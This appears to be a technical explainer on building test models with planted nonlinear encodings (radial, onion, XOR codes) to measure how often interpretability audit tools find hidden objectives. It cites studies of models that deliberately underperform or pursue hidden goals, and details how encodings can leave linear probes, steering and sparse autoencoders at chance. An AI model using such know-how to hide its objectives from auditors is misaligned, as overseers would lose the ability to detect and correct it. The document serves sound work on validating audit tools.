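# Test models with planted nonlinear encodings for validating interpretability audit tools

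## Why audit tools are tested on networks with known contents

Interpretability is the study of which numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and what those numbers represent. The field exists because engineers specify how a network learns, but training determines what it learns, so nobody can find that out by reading the program code. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list tasks for which they think testing a model from outside is not enough. These include finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal and verifying that a capability is absent, since a behavioural test can only confirm that one is present.

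Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines alignment audits as "systematic investigations into whether models are pursuing hidden objectives". The auditor may chat with the model, search its training data, or apply tools to its internal numbers. If a tool finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell from that result alone whether the model hides nothing or the tool missed something. Neel Nanda asks "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025).

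How much a clean audit result should reassure an auditor depends on how often the tool finds things that are there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains something hidden, and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that probability to only 40% if the tool detects one in three hidden items, but to below 5% if it detects nineteen in twenty. Auditors can measure this detection rate only on models whose contents are known.

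Researchers build or train networks to contain something known, so that they can score a tool on finding it. These networks are test models, which many papers call "model organisms". The ground truth is what the builder knows the test model contains and how the model uses it. Anthropic said it planted an objective in a model because a known objective gives clear criteria for grading auditors' answers. The objective was to please the reward model that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale, with 56 language models that each carry one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access named the right behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, with ten guesses per run.

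### What the tools read

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could only compute weighted sums of the original inputs, which a single layer can already do.

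A layer's activations are the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one axis per number, so a layer with 1,000 outputs maps each input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A builder who plants a trigger, secret or objective makes it affect where those points fall.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also keep a running total, the residual stream. For each token (a word or part of a word) the model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its updates to the list:

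new activations = old activations + attention update + MLP update

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list of numbers separately, using a ReLU or a similar function. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it remains unless a later layer cancels it.

### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. If "this text is in French" has a direction φ, then French text shifts the activations along φ. Projecting the activations onto φ measures this shift, and adding a multiple of φ pushes the model towards behaving as it does on French text. In a linear encoding like this, moving the activations along one fixed direction changes the stored value.

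The hypothesis comes in two strengths, which Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, took care to separate. In the wording of Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, the weak version is that some concepts are linearly encoded and the strong version is that all are. On the strong version the activations h break up into a sum,

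h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a concept's direction and each α is how strongly the concept is present. A complete list of the directions would then be a complete list of what the model represents.

The weak version is well supported. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites the success of linear readouts and interventions across very different settings. There is also a mechanical reason to expect directions, since a neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum and can pick up a linearly encoded item in a single step. But finding many directions does not show that there is nothing else to find, as Smith argued. In a later review, Smith thought the essay should have called the strong version plainly wrong. Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample in small recurrent networks that distinguish stored tokens by order of magnitude.

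A linear tool can fail to read features even when they are stored linearly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature). A network can hold many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, but the overlapping directions interfere with one another. With m features of which at most k are active, a nonlinear decoder needs on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions to recover them all, while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k². So when a linear probe fails, the encoding may still be linear, with too much interference between features for the probe to recover them.

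### Four tools and what they assume

A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The researcher collects inputs with and without the item, records the activations, and fits the weights to separate the two groups. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an example of current practice, tests ten linear probes on a single test model. Some are fitted as classifiers and others are computed from group averages. The paper chooses each probe's layer beforehand by AUC on held-out data from the original model.

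Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model does. In the difference-of-means recipe, the researcher computes this vector by subtracting the average activations over inputs without the item from the average over inputs with it. Sheshadri and colleagues computed one such vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses at layer 40, then added it at every token position to try to make the model admit its planted behaviour. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) names the linear representation hypothesis as the theoretical foundation of steering. Steering relies on this hypothesis because the same vector must have the same effect whatever activations it is added to.

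A sparse dictionary needs no labels. It is a large learned set of directions, few of them active at once, that together rebuild the activations. Researchers usually train it as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works in two steps:

z = σ(W_in·h + b), then ĥ = W_out·z

Here σ is a ReLU or a similar function, z is a list several times longer than h, and training rewards a reconstruction ĥ that is close to h and uses few nonzero entries in z. Each entry of z works like a small linear probe and adds a fixed direction to ĥ, much as a steering vector does. Garg and colleagues likewise say that the SAE design relies on both linear representation and linear accessibility.

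The auditor looks at which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features activate and guesses their meaning from the inputs that activate them. These guesses are open to doubt even when the ground truth is known. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of test models that underperform on purpose, reports SAE features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in two such models, and treats them as weak evidence at most.

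An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the values from another input, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose a network outputs the two letters it is given, and a researcher thinks a certain part of its activations holds the first letter. The researcher runs the network on "ab" and on "cd", copies that part from the second run into the first, and lets the network finish. If the guess was right, the output is "cb".

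Probes, difference-of-means steering and sparse autoencoders all rely on the assumption that the item lies along a direction. Interchange interventions don't require this assumption, because the researcher chooses how to divide the activations into parts to swap. Csordás and colleagues point out that these parts could come from any invertible transformation of the activations, although in practice researchers nearly always swap whole vectors, single neurons or linear subspaces.

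### What linear test models leave out

A radial code stores an item as distance from a central point, regardless of direction. For example, activations might lie at +1 or −1 along some axis, equally often, when an input contains the item, and at 0 when it doesn't. Distance from 0 then shows perfectly whether the item is present, but both groups have a mean of 0, so the difference-of-means method returns a vector of length zero.

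Two other kinds of nonlinear encoding recur in the literature. An onion code stores several items in the same directions at different orders of magnitude, so a decoder must extract them one after another. A conjunctive code stores an item so that it can be read only from a combination of two or more other features. A scalar code also uses magnitude, storing a number as the position along its own direction, but a probe can read it easily, so magnitude alone does not make an encoding nonlinear.

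If every test model stores its secret linearly, a tool's detection rate applies only to linear secrets. Even a high rate gives no information about how well the tool detects radial or conjunctive secrets, because it was never tested on any. Fine-tuned language models add a further problem, since their builders usually know what they planted but not its format. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the behaviours and the training data, but the training process determined how the weights would store them. A collection of 56 such models might include several nonlinear encodings or none.

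The omission matters because ordinary training does not always produce directions, as the recurrent networks above show. How often it produces other encodings in large models is an empirical question, and a tool that detects only directions is poorly suited to answering it.

### Four checks on a planted encoding

The remedy is to plant an item in a nonlinear form on purpose. That is harder than it sounds, because a network can satisfy its builder's training objective in ways the builder did not intend. A planted nonlinear encoding can score a tool only if four things hold:

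1. The item is present in the activations.
2. The model uses it.
3. No linear copy remains where the tool looks.
4. A matched linear version exists as a control.

If the builder wrote the weights by hand, the construction may be enough to show that the planted item is present. Otherwise the builder has to train a decoder flexible enough to read the intended encoding, and a decoder's success can mislead. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two known quantities through a fixed random map and then through an untrained ReLU network. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. The trained and untrained networks did differ in how much of the variance in their activations the two quantities explained linearly. The share was 0.99 for a trained network with a width of 1,024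 and strong regularisation, and roughly 0.2 for the random one. A more flexible decoder is even more able to compute an item from its ingredients rather than read it from the network. The builder should therefore run the same decoder on an untrained network, or on one without the planted item, and count only the difference in performance as evidence that the item is present.

Activations can also encode an item without that item affecting the model's output. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. Interchange interventions are the natural way to test whether the model uses an item. For a radial code, the researcher moves a point outwards to the distance that marks the item as present and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the model is probably relying on something else, in which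 case a tool that left out the radial code was correct.

A linear copy is a second trace of the item, in the same layer or another, that a linear probe can still read. If one survives, a probe may score well by reading it, and the builder may wrongly conclude that probes can handle nonlinear codes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact criterion for ruling out such a copy. It proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same in every class. One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the class average. If the class averages coincide, the predictor can do no better than give that one prediction every time. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) connects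 the theorem with the difference-of-means vector, which for two classes is the only direction an eraser has to project away.

Comparing class averages is therefore a quick first test for a linear copy, but it can miss one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUC measures ranking, not convex loss, so a linear score can stay informative when the averages agree. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for three quarters of the inputs with the item, −3 for the other quarter, and 0 for inputs without it. Both class averages are 0, so a probe fitted by logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss, learns nothing. Yet the coordinate has an AUC of 0.75, and with classes of equal size a threshold at 0.5 sorts 87.5% of inputs correctly. The builder should measure the best linear AUC directly as well as the averages.

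A builder can reasonably require that there be no linear copies of an item at the particular layer and token position where the tool looks, but can seldom require this throughout the network. A trace that an early layer writes into the residual stream tends to persist in later layers. The output scores are also close to a weighted sum of the last activations, so an item that changes the answer will usually have become linearly readable by then.

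The matched control is needed because tools can fail for ordinary reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several for SAEs: the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. If an SAE misses a radial secret, the builder needs to know whether the same SAE recipe finds the same secret, at similar strength and in the same architecture, when it is encoded along a direction. The two versions should also come from the same training procedure as far as possible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of a test model depends strongly on how its builders trained it. If the nonlinear and linear models came from different recipes, they would differ in at least two respects, encoding and training,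 and the builder could not tell from the tool's score which one mattered.

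## What each kind of encoding does to a probe, a steering vector and a dictionary

If the activations take only a few known values, you can work out what linear tools can detect by calculating their best possible scores, without training anything. Real activations add noise and thousands of other features, so these scores describe ideal conditions and don't predict how a tool will perform on a real network.

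### Codes that linear tools can still read

Suppose a network stores a person's age as the position x along one axis, so that x = 30 for a thirty-year-old. This is a scalar code. Linear regression recovers the age, a threshold at 18 separates adults from children, and adding 5 along the axis raises the stored age by five years.

An axis that encodes age linearly does not linearly encode whether someone is in their forties. That property is true from 40 to 50 and false on both sides, so no single threshold detects it and no fixed shift along the axis makes it true for everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how small networks represent more features than they have dimensions, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

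Linear tools can also handle some combinations of features. Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, on separate axes as 0 or 1, and the hidden item is "a AND b". The sum a + b is 2 when both bits are 1 and at most 1 otherwise, so a linear probe with a threshold at 1.5 detects the AND without error. Steering also works if the vector is long enough. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference of means is (2/3, 2/3). Adding it to (1, 0) raises the sum to 7/3, which is past the threshold, but adding it to (0, 0) raises the sum only to 4/3. The vector (1, 1), which is 1.5 times as long, switches the AND on from every starting point.

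A sparse dictionary may even give the AND its own latent (an entry in the dictionary's list z). With one latent for each bit, an average of one latent is active per input. With three latents, for "only a", "only b" and "both", the average falls to three quarters and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the version in which one latent represents the AND. Putting a secret behind an AND therefore hides very little. A conjunctive code defeats linear tools only if no weighted sum of the features can separate the two cases.

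### Two bits on one axis

A network can also store two unrelated bits, A and B, as a position x on a single axis. The sign of x gives A and its size gives B, where size 1 means B = 1 and size 2 means B = 0.

| A | B | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

This is the simplest radial code, with B stored as distance from zero. One small trained text classifier stores a feature in much the same way. If all four rows are equally common, a threshold at 0 reads A perfectly.

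For B, however, logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. The inputs with B = 1 lie at +1 and −1, and those with B = 0 lie at +2 and −2, so both groups average 0, and the theorem in *LEACE* gives this result whenever the averages are equal. The AUC is 0.5 because +2 is above both +1 and −1, and −2 is below both, so a random input with B = 1 has a larger x than a random input with B = 0 exactly half the time.

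A threshold can still beat guessing. Predicting B = 1 whenever x is above −1.5 is correct in three of the four rows and wrong only at +2, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression does not find this rule, because any slope that lowers the loss at −2 raises it by at least as much at +2. A builder who wants to know how well a linear rule can predict B should therefore compute the best single-threshold accuracy as well as the AUC.

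The AUC is exactly 0.5 because of symmetry. Suppose each group of activations is symmetric about the same central point. Reflecting every activation through that point leaves both groups unchanged but reverses the order of their scores along any probe direction. Activations from one group must therefore score higher than those from the other as often as they score lower. Equal averages alone do not guarantee this, so a builder who wants to rule out a linear copy has good reason to aim for symmetry.

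How well the encoding hides B also depends on the data. If A = 1 for 90% of inputs, most inputs with B = 0 lie at +2 and most with B = 1 lie at +1. The averages are now 1.6 and 0.8, and ranking the inputs by −x predicts B with an AUC of 0.9. An auditor who tested only on such data would conclude that B is linear, which is nearly true for those inputs. This suggests splitting the data by a feature the auditor already knows and fitting a separate probe to each part, which takes little extra work. Among inputs with A = 1, a threshold at 1.5 separates the two values of B perfectly.

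On balanced data the difference of means is zero, so the steering recipe returns no vector. An auditor could still try pushes by hand. Suppose the next layer treats B as 1 whenever the size of x is below 1.5. A push of +1 turns −2 into −1, which switches B on, but it turns +2 into +3, which leaves B off. No single push switches B on from both values, because the push must lie between −3.5 and −0.5 when x is +2, but between +0.5 and +3.5 when x is −2.

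Switching B off is easier. Adding 4 moves every row to +2 or beyond, although it also sets A to 1 everywhere. To change B without changing A, the auditor needs an operation that depends on x, such as halving or doubling it.

Squaring recovers B because it removes the sign, leaving x² equal to 1 or 4, which a threshold at 2.5 separates. A network can also remove the sign with two neurons, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. B is then linearly readable in the next layer, which is one reason a builder can seldom keep linear copies of B out of the whole network. An auditor has a harder task because they don't know which axis to square. A probe that uses every square and pairwise product of 1,000 activations has 500,500 weights to fit, compared with 1,000 for a linear probe, so it can fit chance patterns in the data far more easily.

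A sparse autoencoder needs only two latents for this axis, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), with decoder directions +1 and −1. The reconstruction z₁ − z₂ equals x exactly, and one latent is active on each input, so the autoencoder does well on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity. But z₁ represents A = 1 and z₂ represents A = 0, while B has no latent of its own and is encoded only in the strength of whichever latent is active.

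Adding latents would not produce a single latent for B, because a ReLU latent is active on one side of a threshold, and no threshold has +1 and −1 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. A larger dictionary could at most gain latents for combinations such as "A = 1 and B = 0". However, the sum of the two latents, z₁ + z₂, is the size of x, so a linear probe on the latents reads B perfectly, while a linear probe on the raw activations fails. An auditor who interprets latents one at a time therefore misses B, even though the dictionary preserves it.

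### Exclusive or

An exclusive or (XOR) is true when two bits differ. If a network stores bits a and b on separate axes as +1 or −1, the XOR is true at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) and false at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Both groups are symmetric about the origin, so they have the same average, and projecting onto any direction gives an AUC of 0.5. The best straight line cuts off one corner and classifies 75% of inputs correctly. The product a·b determines the XOR exactly, since it is −1 when the bits differ and +1 when they agree.

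The arithmetic is close to that of the one-axis code. Along the diagonal, (a + b)/2 is 0 when the bits differ and +1 or −1 when they agree, so the XOR could also be called a radial code on that diagonal. Unlike in the one-axis code, a and b are themselves features, each with its own direction. A dictionary with latents for a and b reconstructs the activations perfectly, but the auditor sees two ordinary features and no sign that the network combines them. Steering fails for the same reason as before. Flipping the XOR means flipping one of the bits, and the direction of that push depends on the bit's current value.

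A failed linear probe is therefore hard to interpret. Neel Nanda gives an example in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Researchers had trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe with one hidden layer could recover whether each square was black, white or empty, and editing the activations using the probe changed which moves the model made. Linear probes could not recover the same information, which seemed to be serious evidence against linear representations. Nanda then found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes could easily recover this, and moving the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves accordingly.

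For an occupied square, the colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The researchers had probed for a combination of two simpler features, which the probe with a hidden layer could compute. So when a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may store the item nonlinearly, or it may store other features linearly, which the probe then combines.

### Rings and spheres

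A radial code can use more than one axis. For example, inputs with B = 1 can fall anywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and inputs with B = 0 anywhere on a circle of radius 2, with all angles equally likely. Both groups are symmetric about the origin, so their averages are equal and every linear score has an AUC of 0.5. The best straight line touches the inner circle and cuts off one third of the outer one. Its accuracy is about 67%, compared with 75% on a single axis.

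Extra dimensions weaken the linear rule further. Its best accuracy is 62.5% for spheres in three dimensions and about 58% in 100 dimensions. Adding more dimensions hardly lowers it, because the outer points stay twice as spread out as the inner ones along any direction. The radius still determines B exactly in any number of dimensions. A builder who wants to leave linear tools as little signal as possible would therefore choose a sphere over a line.

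A steering vector that moves a point from the outer circle to the inner one must point toward the centre, so each angle needs a different vector. Scaling the activations up or down works, as it did on one axis.

A dictionary can split the outer circle among three latents with evenly spaced directions. Each is active only beyond a line tangent to the inner circle, so it responds to a 120° arc of the outer circle and to nothing on the inner one. Training might not put the thresholds there, and even if it did, the auditor would have to notice that three latents with different directions belong together. Latents with lower thresholds respond to both circles and carry little information about B.

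Transformers further restrict radial codes, because a normalisation step usually rescales the activations before an attention or MLP block reads them. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that one such step, RMSNorm, fixes the length of the whole vector at √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the planted radius is the length of the whole vector, RMSNorm erases it. The code therefore has to occupy only some of the dimensions, so that its size relative to the rest of the vector survives.

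### Digits at different scales

The simplest onion code holds two random digits from 0 to 9, t₁ and t₂, on one axis:

h = t₁ + 0.1·t₂

so that 7 and 3 become 7.3. A linear regression on h explains 99% of the variance of t₁. For t₂ the share is 0.1²/(1 + 0.1²), or about 1%, because nearly all the variation in h comes from t₁. A linear probe for "t₂ is at least 5" has an AUC of 0.55. When two inputs have different values of t₁, comparing their h is no better than guessing about t₂, and only one pair in ten has the same t₁.

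But the decimal part of h gives t₂ exactly. A decoder rounds h down to get t₁, subtracts it, and multiplies the remainder by 10. If h held more digits, the decoder would repeat these steps for each one.

Steering works better than one would expect from the probe's score. Inputs with t₂ of at least 5 have an average h of 5.2, and the others have an average of 4.7, so the difference-of-means vector is +0.5. Adding it to h when t₂ is below 5 raises that digit by 5 and leaves t₁ alone, so 7.3 becomes 7.8. It causes errors only when t₂ is already at least 5, because it then changes both digits, as when 7.8 becomes 8.3. An onion code is therefore easy to edit with fixed vectors, even though it is hard to read with them. Csordás and colleagues used this in their recurrent networks, replacing a stored token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled to suit the position.

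A dictionary can rebuild this axis with a single latent equal to h. Its activation follows t₁ almost perfectly, so an auditor would label it t₁. Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders are confined to linear decoding, and proposes one that refines its first estimate in several steps, each correcting what the current estimate leaves unexplained. Vompa designed it for interference between features that the network stores linearly. On this axis one latent already explains all of h, so the later steps have nothing to correct. To separate the digits, a tool would need the information that t₁ is a whole number.

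### Nonlinear compression and its costs

An appendix to the paper by Elhage and colleagues describes almost the same arithmetic as a way for a network to save space. It packs two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and below 1, into one number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and Z is a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.74 and y = 0.3, the result is t = (7 + 0.3)/10 = 0.73. Multiplying t by 10 gives 7.3. The decimal part gives y exactly, but the whole part only narrows x to between 0.7 and 0.8.

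With Z = 3 and perfect rounding, a decoder that guesses the middle of the interval for x has an average squared error of 1/108 (about 0.009), compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) for keeping y alone and always guessing x = 0.5. A network cannot compute the sudden jumps that rounding requires, but it can replace each jump with a steep slope. Elhage's team found that the scheme still beat linear alternatives, such as keeping one number or storing the average, with slopes as wide as 0.1 and Z as low as 3.

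They nevertheless doubt that networks use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the numbers before doing much with them. Gradient descent would have to learn matching packing and unpacking steps, both with near-jumps. These steps also take neurons, and the appendix estimates that the scheme becomes worthwhile only at about 36. If a network did learn such a scheme, they expect that researchers could reverse-engineer the unpacking like any other part of the network. The exception would be a network that did complex computation on the packed numbers, which they think unlikely.

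Noise is also a problem for codes with jumps. Vompa points out that the error in reading a linear code is proportional to the noise, but a small error in a code with jumps can produce a completely different value. For example, subtracting 0.05 from h = 7.0 changes the digits from 7 and 0 to 6 and 9.

These arguments seem stronger against packed digits than against radial codes. Two neurons can read the size of x, and noise of 0.05 is too small to make a size of 1 look like a size of 2. The arguments are also about efficiency, which matters less if a builder plants the code on purpose or penalizes linear readability during training.

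### When the decoder is too flexible

The right nonlinear decoder can read every one of these codes, but replacing linear probes with the most flexible decoder available would make a successful readout weak evidence. Such a decoder can succeed whether or not the network uses the item, or even represents it in any meaningful sense. For example, there are 16 ways to label four distinct activations on a line with 0s and 1s. A single threshold can reproduce 8 of them, so its success rules out the other 8. An unrestricted function can reproduce all 16, so its success shows only that the four activations differ.

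*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interchange interventions, which test whether a network's output changes as predicted, stop being a safeguard if the researcher may transform the activations in any invertible way before swapping parts. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables. An alignment map then converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for those variables. The researcher swaps these coordinates between two inputs, converts back, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

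Sutter's team proved that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gets a perfect score, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
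5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer, but the idea behind it is simple. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables and place them in the chosen coordinates. Because every output is reachable, the conversion back can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can then do all of the algorithm's computation.

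The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but the team also managed to train some. In one task, the model read a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. The team used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned models of all sizes with the proposed algorithm. These maps scored 100% even on models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose during training, roughly in step with the model's ability.

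A test with a planted algorithm bears directly on audit tools. The network received six vectors and had to answer "true" if either of two conditions held:

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and joins them with "or". Another checks whether x₃ = x₄, checks whether either of the other pairs matches, and joins the results with "and". They always give the same answer, so they can be distinguished only by a network's internals. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm and then tested it for both. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored almost perfectly and the second about 0.75. When they planted the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 0.65. With flexible maps, the two algorithms scored nearly the same in both experiments, so the score no longer identified the planted one.

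The task here was easy for linear maps because the builders had assigned each planted variable its own set of neurons. If they had planted the variables in a radial code, linear maps could have scored poorly even on the right algorithm. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map can miss nonlinear codes, while an unrestricted map fits almost anything. The paper finds no principled way to choose a map between these extremes.

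How much this matters in practice depends on whether the maps generalise. Sutter's team describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When the training and test sentences used different sets of names, their maps could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model but still aligned the fully trained model perfectly. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, every map they tried also failed on one algorithm, which copies the whole first vector. Scores stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were too small. Maps of realistic size can therefore fail, and those failures are informative. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even on random models, so an ordinary train-test split is too weak a check.

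Philosophers had met this problem long before, in the "triviality arguments" about when a physical system counts as running a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recalls that these arguments convinced many that a mere mapping between the system's states and the program's is not enough. The paper proposes judging mappings by how they support generalisation and prediction. It also shows that any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables gives an equally valid causal description, so some freedom is unavoidable. For instance, storing A and B is equivalent to storing A and whether A and B agree. An invertible description is therefore not necessarily the right one. The Othello researchers had met a similar choice between colour and ownership.

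*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three more specific safeguards. Each variable of the algorithm must come from a separate group of network variables. A test penalises maps that implicitly assume away a causal influence. Researchers should also intervene on several variables at once, which can expose interactions that single swaps miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

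The builder of a test model has a simpler remedy. Because the builder knows the code, they can fix the form of the decoder in advance. A decoder that may use only the distance from one centre has few parameters, and it can fail, for example on an untrained network. An auditor has to try one restricted form after another, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. No list of forms could be complete, because cryptographic constructions show that, under standard assumptions, a builder can plant behaviour in some networks that no efficient method can detect.

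## Networks written by hand or compiled from a program

The most direct way to know what a network contains is to choose its weights instead of training them. The builder then knows where each variable is encoded in the activations and which later layer uses it. This settles two of the four checks on a planted encoding: whether the variable is present and whether the model uses it. Setting thousands of weights by hand is slow, so researchers usually write a short program and compile it into weights.

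### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. Multiplying `indices` by 3, for example, gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. RASP moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together act like an attention head. `select` compares two variables at every pair of positions and records the results in a table of 0s and 1s. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions that each row of the table selects. If three positions hold 10, 20 and 30 and the last row selects the first two, the last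 position receives 15.

### Six steps from program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without normalisation layers. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes at each position what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
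```

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select–aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
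5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and stacks the blocks into a model.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The result for frac_prevs has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions encode the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs as numbers.

The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because every Tracr model starts with one. Given the input "xacx" after a start-of-sequence marker, the first MLP writes 1 into the is_x dimension at both x's and leaves 0 elsewhere. The second attention layer averages is_x over the current and earlier tokens and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into the frac_prevs dimension. The last MLP also does nothing, and the output layer reads the answer from frac_prevs.

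### Why linear probes can read every variable

The programmer chooses one of two encodings for each variable. A categorical variable gets a one-hot encoding, which has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value. The choice matters because Tracr's attention heads can compare only categorical variables, and averaging over several positions works only for numerical ones.

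Both encodings suit linear tools. A probe can compute the answer to any yes-or-no question about a one-hot variable by giving weight 1 to the values for which the answer is yes. A numerical variable is a scalar code, which works with both regression and steering. The variables don't interfere with each other, because Tracr gives each one its own subspace, orthogonal (at right angles) to all the others, throughout the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) traces the need for orthogonal subspaces to RASP itself, which uses categorical sequences and yes-or-no attention patterns.

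Tracr also aligns its variables with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can read them off a printout. Lindner et al. suggest rotating the space to obscure this alignment. Rotation would stop someone from reading the variables off single coordinates, but a linear probe would still work because the encoding would remain linear.

### What a builder would have to change

Tracr has no radial variable type, but its elementwise operations can compute any function. A programmer could therefore encode two bits, A and B, in one numerical variable x, using its sign for A and its size (1 or 2) for B. A later operation could then recover B from the size.

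A naive version of this program would fail as a test model. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so x might never appear in the compiled network. The network also keeps the one-hot encoding of the original tokens through to the last layer, so a linear probe could read B from it.

Moving x to another position first would avoid both problems. Suppose the vocabulary has four equally common tokens, one for each combination of A and B, and successive tokens are independent. The first MLP writes x at every position. An attention head copies x from the previous position, and the next MLP recovers the previous token's B from the size of the copy. Between that head and that MLP, the activations at the new position contain the previous token's B only as a size, so every linear probe for it there has an AUC of 0.5. In the matched linear control, the sign would store B and the size would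 store A. This design follows from the published description of Tracr's blocks, but a builder would still have to compile and test it.

One of Tracr's example programs already contains the arithmetic for an onion code. To sort a list with duplicates, the program adds a small multiple of each token's position to its value, so a 7 in position 3 might become 7.3. But sorting requires an attention head to compare these sums, and heads accept only categorical variables, so Tracr gives every possible sum its own dimension. A probe can then detect position 3 by adding up the dimensions for all sums that end in .3. To keep both digits on one axis, the programmer would have to declare the sum numerical and decode it with an MLP. Tracr's numerical MLPs divide the axis into buckets around the values that can occur, so two decimal digits would need about a hundred buckets.

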